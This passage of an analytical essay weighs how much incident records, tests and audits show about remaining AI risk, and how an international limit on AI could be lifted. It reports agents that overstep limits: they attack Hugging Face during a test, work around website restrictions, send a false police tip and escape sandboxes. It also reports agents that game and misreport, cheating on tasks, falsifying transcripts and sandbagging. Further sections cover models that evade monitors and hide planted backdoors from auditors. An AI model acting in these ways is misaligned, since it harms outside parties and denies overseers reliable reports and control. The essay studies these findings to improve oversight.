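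Disruption leaves some traces, though they may take years to surface. In 2011 American forces captured thousands of Osama bin Laden's files in Pakistan. The scholar Nelly Lahoud, who studied them, concluded that the American invasion of Afghanistan had shattered al-Qaeda, which could no longer mount large attacks abroad, although bin Laden still wanted to. This partly supports both sides. Military action had disrupted a determined enemy, but for years afterwards officials overestimated what that enemy could do. Faulty bombs may be another trace. Airport screening probably pushed the Christmas Day bomber towards a device that was easy to hide but hard to set off.

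Later attacks count against any claim that the threat had vanished. A gunman who declared loyalty to Islamic State killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Mueller's argument can accommodate such attacks, because he was questioning the scale of the danger and the cost of the response. With the engineer Mark Stewart, he calculated in 2011 how many attacks would justify the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security. They assumed that the spending would reduce losses by 45%. If each successful attack would cost $100 million, roughly the damage they expected from a bomb like the one in Times Square, the break-even number *n* satisfies:

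n × $100 million × 0.45 = $75 billion

To justify its cost, the counter-terrorism spending would have to prevent about 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would otherwise succeed. Nobody believed the threat was that large. But the result depends heavily on how much damage each attack is assumed to do. If each did $200 billion in damage, a common estimate for September 2001, the same formula gives five attacks every six years. Defenders of the spending would then need evidence that terrorists could have repeated September 2001 almost every year. Bin Laden's files suggest that al-Qaeda could not, at least after it lost Afghanistan.

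## Advanced AI: what incidents and tests say about remaining risk

People draw opposite lessons for AI from past computer scares. In *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a software maintenance specialist describes the date change as a catastrophe that the world prevented by heeding warnings in time, and hopes that work on advanced AI will go the same way. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees a recurring scare. Lawson was responding to a news report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major disaster, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within six to twelve months. American officials, researchers and security firms have been staging such scenarios since the 1990s, and Lawson thinks AI companies now use them to influence Congress.

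That history is a good reason to discount a warning backed only by the seriousness of the people giving it. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the older scenarios concerned human attackers using ordinary software. The companies' forecast at least has a date. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, the forecast will have failed, unless someone can show what prevented the attack.

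### Where the Y2K comparison fails

The essay also suggests several reasons why the world handled Y2K better than COVID-19. Y2K had a definite end date. Its faults did not adapt to repairs, whereas a virus can adapt by mutating. Anyone could change an unrepaired system's clock to see what would happen. One reply adds that each system needed a single repair at some point over several years, while pandemic measures had to continue indefinitely.

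AI has none of these advantages. Dangerous failures are not due on any known date, so there is no date after which fewer can be expected. Programmers could repair a date fault completely, but nobody knows how to repair an AI model completely. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". The hazard also changes as models improve. A payroll program that passed a clock test in 1998 would still work in 2000, but this year's test results are a poor guide to next year's model. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, whereas a payroll program could not detect that the date was false.

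### What a record without catastrophe can rule out

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. To see how little that proves, suppose that every trial of a system has the same unknown probability *p* of disaster and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a disaster is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the clean record even more surprising. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

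p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

The AI record is very short when counted in years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the four quiet years since put the upper bound on the risk at 53% a year by the exact formula. Few people think the risk was that high, but the quiet years alone cannot rule it out.

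Counting tasks instead of years makes *n* much larger but helps less than one might expect. If people give AI systems a billion tasks in a year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is three in a billion per task. At that rate, another billion tasks the next year would produce three catastrophes on average.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which considered programs whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a disaster would require all the versions to fail together. Butler and Finelli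 replied that nobody could test whether the versions failed independently at such low rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and the system then runs for a time *t* without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *s* is:

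t / (t + s)

After ten quiet years, the chance of ten more is 50%, and after four quiet years, the chance of a fifth is 80%. An observer who already had good reason to think the system was safe can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason rather than from the quiet years.

### Trials that count for less

Unlike the makers of aircraft software, AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they could run three million short trials. Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Making the trials independent and representative of real use is harder. The table shows how much the evidence from three million clean trials can shrink.

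| Problem with the trials | Trials that still count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| Nine-tenths used an older model that behaves differently | 300,000 | 10 in a million |
| The model recognises 96% of them as tests and always behaves well in those | 120,000 | 25 in a million |
| They ran in batches of 1,000 that succeed or fail together | 3,000 | 1,000 in a million |

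If all these problems occurred together, only twelve trials would count and the upper bound would be about 22%. All the figures except the 96% are invented, but each problem is real.

Trials of an older model provide some evidence about a new one, because the two usually share much of their training. But nobody knows how much of that evidence carries over, and the new model may be able to do harm that the old one could not attempt.

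Agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, can also fail together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating spreads between them. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, with 34% of agents cheating. Testing such agents one at a time would badly underestimate how much they cheat in groups.

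Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. A model can consider this question without answering it correctly or behaving differently as a result, so the table's figure for recognised tests is close to a worst case. But testers cannot assume that a model that suspects a test behaves as it would in ordinary use.

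A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. The Next Web describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Some of the models attacked real companies' systems. Good behaviour in tests that a model recognises is therefore not enough to show that it is safe, because it may cause damage when it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

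### Why nobody sees a past extinction

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that risk estimates drawn from history are biased, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Every observer finds a past without extinction, however high the risk was. On this view, humanity's survival is no evidence that the risk was low.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument. Survival is more probable when the risk is low, so survivors can treat their survival as evidence of low risk, even though they could not have observed the alternative. In a well-known example, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and survives. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

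The dispute is about whether one's own existence counts as evidence or only as a condition for having evidence. In the earlier example of ten quiet years, survival on Thomas's view is about nine times as probable with no threat as with a 20% yearly risk, while on the opposing view it is not evidence for either. The choice between these views matters little for deciding whether to close an emergency body, because on both, survival barely helps distinguish an absent threat from one the body is holding back. The choice also matters only for disasters that leave no survivors, since people remain to count smaller disasters and near misses.

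### Incidents in 2026

One near miss began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

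The count measures participation in one incident, and how alarming it looks depends on which group of agents it is compared with. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents launched, but more than half of the agents that had found the others. Contact between agents seems to have mattered a great deal, as in Vaid's experiments.

OpenAI held the data, set the dates the investigators could examine, gave them six days on its premises and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so many that they had to rely on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording, but that they stand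 by their findings.

One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the American agency that investigates air crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants future investigations to go further and trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

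Fewer agents might join the next attack even if they had not become safer. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and those agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. Fixing the tasks would lower the count without changing how agents behave when they get stuck. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so a lower count could result from less reliable records.

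Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

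This report covers what one company found in its own files. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which should reduce such incidents even if the models have not changed. But the evaluations can no longer show what the models would do with a live connection. Incidents also take time to detect. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report the false tip, so a low count for recent weeks may only mean that nobody has found the incidents yet.

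Anthropic has also looked for agents that break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it found no escapes to forbidden outside resources in recent evaluations run with its own sandbox tools. It did find configuration errors that models had exploited, though without compromising outside systems. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person. Blocked attempts are useful warning signs, but outsiders can use them as evidence only if the company publishes how many attempts and runs there were.

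Government testers have had incidents too. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, far beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If there were few incidents in September, that would be partly because AISI was running fewer tests.

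These incidents are evidence that the hazard is real, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Many happened in hacking tests, some with the usual safeguards switched off, and the known damage was limited. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them would require a record of how often such incidents lead to something much worse, and no such record exists.

### Cheating rates

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

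Gray Swan writes and runs the tests, and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its results are therefore better evidence than a developer's account of its own model, the source of most public safety figures. But the tests are small. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model had 125 runs, and even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 2.4% on the failure rate. If the five repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, the bound would be about 11%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is still far too large to be chance, so the tests can compare models, but they cannot show that a model is extremely reliable.

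*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a precursor because a model may behave the same way when more is at stake. Some evidence for this comes from an Anthropic study, described in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the study does not show that a model with a low cheating rate is safe in other ways.

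Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully auditors check. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites earlier audits of hacking tests that found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Its own audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of the successes under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models, so more careful checking may explain only part of the gap. NIST, the American standards agency whose audit produced the 0.3%, warned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not a definitive measure of any model's behaviour.

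Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating was of a different kind. Cheating can become more worrying even as its rate falls. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

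Reports from ordinary users avoid the artificial setting of a test but have other problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well. The total could fall because agents improved or because users stopped posting. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also notes that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak, so two people could count the same events and get different totals.

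### Fewer incidents or fewer detections

Unlike these counts, AISI's December 2026 report measures how well monitors can detect what agents do. In one experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while another program monitored their actions without access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

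The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result is evidence of what the model can do when told to, but not of how often it would try on its own.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to monitors. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, according to 凤凰网. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can reason this far without writing has less need to reveal its plans. In May AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked but relied on features that future models might lack. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill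 and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those features were weakening by December, some faster than the institute had expected.

Weaker monitoring can look like progress. Suppose agents make 1,000 forbidden attempts in each of two years, and monitors miss 15% of them in the first year and 45% in the second. Known attempts fall from 850 to 550, a drop of 35%, although the agents behave as before.

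Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it can be to tell whether a model is safer or only behaves better when it is tested. OpenAI ran its own tests and chose which results to publish. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but in two other tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The system card, OpenAI's safety assessment, adds that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. The model also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but the rate alone cannot show whether it cheats less or recognises the scenarios as tests.

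Concern about hidden misbehaviour can become an argument that no evidence could refute. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could be true, since more capable agents might hide their failures better. But treating every new incident as proof of danger and every quiet month as proof of concealment repeats General DeWitt's mistake in 1942, when he took the absence of sabotage as evidence that it was coming.

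Testers can avoid this by measuring detection separately, using cases where they already know the answer. When AISI studied cheating in July 2026, it ran its monitor on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. It still described the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. If the monitor keeps finding known cases as reliably as before, and testers run as many trials of the same difficulty, a fall in detected cheating is good evidence that the models cheat less. The known cases have to include new kinds of cheating as models improve, because the monitor may miss these even if it catches older kinds.

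## A certificate of reduced AI risk that could be refused or withdrawn

An international limit on advanced AI would need a rule for lifting it, but proposals for such limits usually describe the restrictions in far more detail than how they would end. Finke (2026) tried to address this omission in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper written for a workshop in July. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Meeting a "relaxation condition" would raise the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" would end the agreement permanently.

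Finke found little to copy in earlier treaties. The paper examines nine treaties on weapons and the environment, and none has a clause that ends the treaty once it has succeeded. Most of their exit clauses are for countries that want to leave while the problem remains.

### Finke's conditions and grades

Finke ranks four criteria for judging possible conditions. The first is accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and other people try to keep it unsatisfied. The second is national sovereignty, because a government that sees no way out is more likely to cheat. The third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition holds, and the fourth is precedent in earlier treaties.

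| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
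| Leaving the condition until later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades for an absence of incidents seem too generous. Finke calls it weak evidence and doubts that a period without incidents under the limits would show that development without them was safe, a problem with any incident-free record. The high grade for verifiability is also doubtful, because incident counts depend on how hard people look, and Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could even cause an incident on purpose.

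Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but that grade applies to the general idea, since Finke sketches several versions and recommends none. One version would require a capable model that resists attempts to extract harmful output. In one such test, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and nobody got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people did so within five days. The limits would have been relaxed under a condition based on the first test but not the second.

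Finke recommends deciding the condition later, which is the only option that was not graded for accuracy. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre.

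This plan has an advantage over an endless mandate, because the agreement lapses unless governments act. But it could lapse because governments quarrelled, even if the danger were as great as ever. The organisation drafting the conditions might also lose its purpose once somebody met them. Finke favours waiting because nobody yet knows how to define sufficient preparedness. Even so, governments could write provisional conditions at the start and revise them on fixed dates, so that everyone would know which evidence to collect.

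### "Justified confidence" and "broad scientific consensus"

Other proposals do state conditions for lifting a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes lifting a worldwide halt once humanity has "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI will not cause catastrophe. The Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists more conditions. One is that the field of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of solving its problems over several years.

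A useful condition needs an observation that would show it unmet and another that would show it met.

| Condition | What would show it unmet | What would show it met |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | Any serious unsolved safety problem | Nothing specified |
| Broad scientific consensus | A survey in which many researchers expect disaster | A survey result above an agreed percentage, which nobody has set |
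| A record of solving alignment problems | Repeated failure on problems chosen beforehand | Solutions to those problems over an agreed period, but nobody has chosen the problems or the period |

Barnett and Scher's "justified confidence" is the worst of these standards, because an official who had to apply it could refuse to lift the halt whatever the researchers achieved. Barnett and Scher think many of the relevant safety problems are still unknown, so solving every known one might not be enough. They expect a halt to last "years, decades, or centuries" and say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap. They were writing a research agenda, though, and they leave most questions about a long halt to people who would have more time and evidence.

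A survey could measure consensus, but today it would show that the condition is not met. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of control. To make the condition usable, somebody would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how many must agree. Even then, the survey would measure opinion rather than the hazard itself. If researchers became less worried because several years had passed without a catastrophe, their consensus would add no evidence beyond the absence of catastrophes.

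A record of solved problems is the most promising of these conditions because it can be based on work that outsiders can check. Finke suggests something similar, a published list like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list would have to exist before the solutions, or whoever wrote it could choose problems they already knew were easy or impossible.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks rules that permit development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he warns that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough. That is a good objection to a single certificate that AI is safe. It is weaker against a certificate that covers one hazard and lifts only the restriction aimed at that hazard.

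### A narrow claim and its predictions

Suppose an emergency body requires companies to get government approval before running an AI agent on a large scale, because the agent might copy itself to outside computers. The certificate could state that an approved model, when told to escape from a standard isolated system with its safeguards off, succeeds in at most one attempt in a thousand. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without an escape to support that claim. The certificate would not cover biological weapons or unemployment, so it would not affect restrictions aimed at those problems.

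Testers have to switch off any protection that would end once the certificate was issued, because a model that fails to escape while government monitors are watching may succeed after they leave. The polio certificate did not address what would happen when the vaccine was withdrawn.

Training compute is easier to measure than ability, but it makes a poor threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained within an unchanged limit could match one that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. Their agreement would also restrict research to slow this trend, but a certificate based on compute alone would soon cover more capable models than intended.

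Before any tests begin, the body should publish the results it expects if the risk has fallen and the results it expects if its own work is only holding the risk down.

| Observation | If the risk has fallen | If the body is holding it down |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' attempts to break rules, including blocked ones | Rare | Common, but mostly blocked |
| Behaviour in isolated tests with safeguards off | Rarely harmful | Often harmful |
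| A small, monitored group of users without the restriction | Few incidents | More incidents than among other users |

It should also attach probabilities. Suppose a good result on the safeguards-off test has a probability of 0.8 if the risk has fallen and 0.1 if the body is holding it down. In the earlier example, those two hypotheses had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 after ten quiet years. A good result would move the odds to about nine to one that the risk has fallen, and a bad result would move them to about four to one that it has not. The body would have to agree to accept either change before it saw the result.

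Simple pass-or-fail tests may be too weak to support such a certificate. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. A single pass is therefore only 1.125 times as likely from the safer system, and it would take 20 passes in a row for that ratio to reach ten to one. Such tests can quickly rule out a terrible system, but they are bad at showing whether a fairly safe one is safe enough.

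### Searching for faults that somebody else planted

To measure how often inspectors would find a real fault, one team can plant faults in AI models and another can look for them without knowing what they are.

Anthropic ran an early version in 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that objective. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

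Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained every version not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

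The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably do better, though stronger target models may also hide their faults better.

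The average combines very different detection rates for different faults. Using conversation alone, the investigator found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read the results of an automated audit, it found the animal-welfare fault in 37 attempts and the habit of agreeing in 41. An inspector who repeats one kind of search may therefore miss the same faults each time, as the smallpox searchers would have missed the same cases if they had always skipped the same villages. Inspectors should vary their methods and publish a separate detection rate for each kind of fault.

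Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so it cannot be used to measure how often an investigator would accuse a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, here to conceal a dangerous ability. One team, mainly from the British government's AI Security Institute, prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the team gave the three harmless ones odd habits to mislead the investigators. After 160 hours of work, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

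False alarms matter because a certificate that inspectors always refuse is as uninformative as one they always grant. If searchers detect a real fault with probability *s* and wrongly accuse a sound model with probability *f*, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by:

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

With *s* = 0.8 and no false alarms, the odds rise fivefold. If the searchers also wrongly flag 60% of sound models, the odds only double. Inspectors therefore need a mixture of sound and faulty models and should not know how many of each there are.

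The searchers also need more than five attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a search detects at least 90% of a certain kind of fault, they would have to find 29 out of 29. If they missed one, they would need 46 attempts in total. Taylor and colleagues accept that their own sample was too small to estimate a detection rate.

The people who plant the faults must keep them secret. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. When the trainer knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the training did not target the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five sizes. A developer who knew which faults the inspectors would look for could likewise remove them and leave the rest.

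Canale also proves that an audit with no false alarms can overstate how well a model behaves but never understate it. Suppose developers have corrected 90 faults and 10 remain hidden, so the true share of corrected faults is 90%. An audit that finds 80% of the hidden faults gives a score of 90 out of 98, or about 92%. A less thorough audit that finds only 20% gives a higher score of 90 out of 92, or about 98%. But if inspectors plant faults and learn that they find only 20% of them, they can infer that the two hidden faults they found probably represent about ten.

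That inference depends on how closely planted faults resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that develops by itself. But training a model directly to conceal something may make it harder to catch, because the model doesn't have to reason about the deception in writing. Inspectors cannot assume that these errors cancel out, so they should plant faults by several methods and use the lowest detection rate unless they have good reason to exclude it.

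An audit's setting can also distort its results. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which 95% of automated audit transcripts seemed less realistic than matching transcripts from ordinary use. A model can use this difference to recognise the audit.

### Raw evidence for people who might disagree

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. An outside inspector who sees only a company's summary, or can only chat with the finished model, may be in the same position as the team that failed.

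The inspectors should receive the model, relevant samples of its training data, and the complete test logs, including failed and abandoned tests. They should also be able to choose some tests themselves. Otherwise the company can decide what evidence is produced and what is published, as the intelligence agencies could when they counted blocked plots.

Companies can reasonably object that this material includes trade secrets and could help a thief or a hostile government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their own inspection scheme. Inspectors could work on the company's premises and publish their findings without the secret material. That still requires trust in the inspectors, so supporters and critics of the mandate should each choose some of them, because each side has a reason to check the other's evidence.

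*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar checks within a hypothetical American government project to build human-level AI. One team would manage the risks, another would estimate them, and a board of technical experts would have legal authority to stop the next stage. Staff who disagreed could appoint someone to argue for them anonymously. Because the board would belong to the project it was judging, an emergency body that adopts this design should add outsiders.

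### Lifting the restrictions in stages

Even a good test can miss problems that appear only in ordinary use. Lifting restrictions one at a time provides further evidence, and it makes sense to start with those that are easiest to reimpose.

| Order | What the body relaxes | How it could reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Special approval for each new use of an existing model | Require approval again |
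| 2 | Limits on how many copies of that model may run | Order the company to shut copies down |
| 3 | The cap on training compute, by a small amount | Delete the new model, if nobody has copied it |
| 4 | The ban on publishing certain research | Almost impossible once people have read it |
| 5 | The ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download | Impossible once people have copies |

Training comes after wider use of existing models because it creates new models to control. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to restrict its use as well as further training. Small steps also reduce a risk that Bostrom describes, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a long pause and AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

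A trial withdrawal is unsafe if the first failure would be irreversible. In the ten-year example, there is a 45% chance that the body is preventing an extra 19% annual risk of disaster. Removing all its protection for three months would therefore carry about a 2% chance of disaster. That risk might be worth taking for the information if the disaster were an expensive computer failure, but not if it were human extinction.

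Staged relaxation does not fully answer this objection. The body may get enough warning to reverse a monitored increase in the number of agents, but it would not get enough warning to reverse the public release of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. For a step like that, it would have to rely on contained tests. If those tests could not distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the body should keep the restriction on release, though it could still lift the others.

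Each trial also has to last long enough for a failure to appear. The polio vaccine switch looked successful for two years while immunity was falling. An AI trial should therefore count incidents and also track the conditions that make a disaster possible, such as how many organisations have a dangerous model.

### When the certificate lapses

New capabilities can make an old certificate worthless, so the certificate should name the models and uses it covers and lapse when those change.

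Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reporting at regular intervals, after a set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a published list. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more chips. In 2025 OpenAI's safety rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the number of chips stayed the same, effective compute would double in about seven and a half months and increase sixfold in about twenty months. Annual certification would then be too infrequent for OpenAI's rule.

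The body should fix the triggers for restoring a restriction before lifting it. Triggers might include a confirmed escape from an isolated system or a fall in the share of planted faults that monitors detect. The threshold for a report should be lower than the threshold for a halt, so that officials have time to investigate. Officials also need to keep the staff and legal authority to act when a trigger is met.

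With too many triggers, the restrictions would return by accident. If ten independent measurements each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur in about 40% of reviews. A single alarm could bring back the restrictions for thirty days while inspectors repeated the test. The restrictions would then end unless the inspectors confirmed the result.

People can also move the thresholds. An official who wants to keep the mandate may demand no more than one escape in ten thousand attempts after a model has achieved one in a thousand, while a company may lobby for a looser limit. Some changes will be necessary because tests can become obsolete. Scher and colleagues would let a small council led by the United States and China change the thresholds after their proposed agreement took effect, so that it could respond quickly to new technology. It would be safer to apply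 any change only to later tests and to publish the next result under both the old and new thresholds. A model that passed the old test would keep its certificate until the next review, unless it had set off a trigger.

### Expiry and ordinary law

Even a clear certificate would not end a mandate if the body could ignore it. The body's powers should therefore expire on a fixed date unless a legislature, or the governments that signed the agreement, votes to renew them. Officials who wanted a renewal would have to present the latest test results, estimate the remaining risk and explain what evidence would have led them to recommend closure. The people who hold the powers should not decide whether to renew them, the way American presidents decide whether to renew a national emergency.

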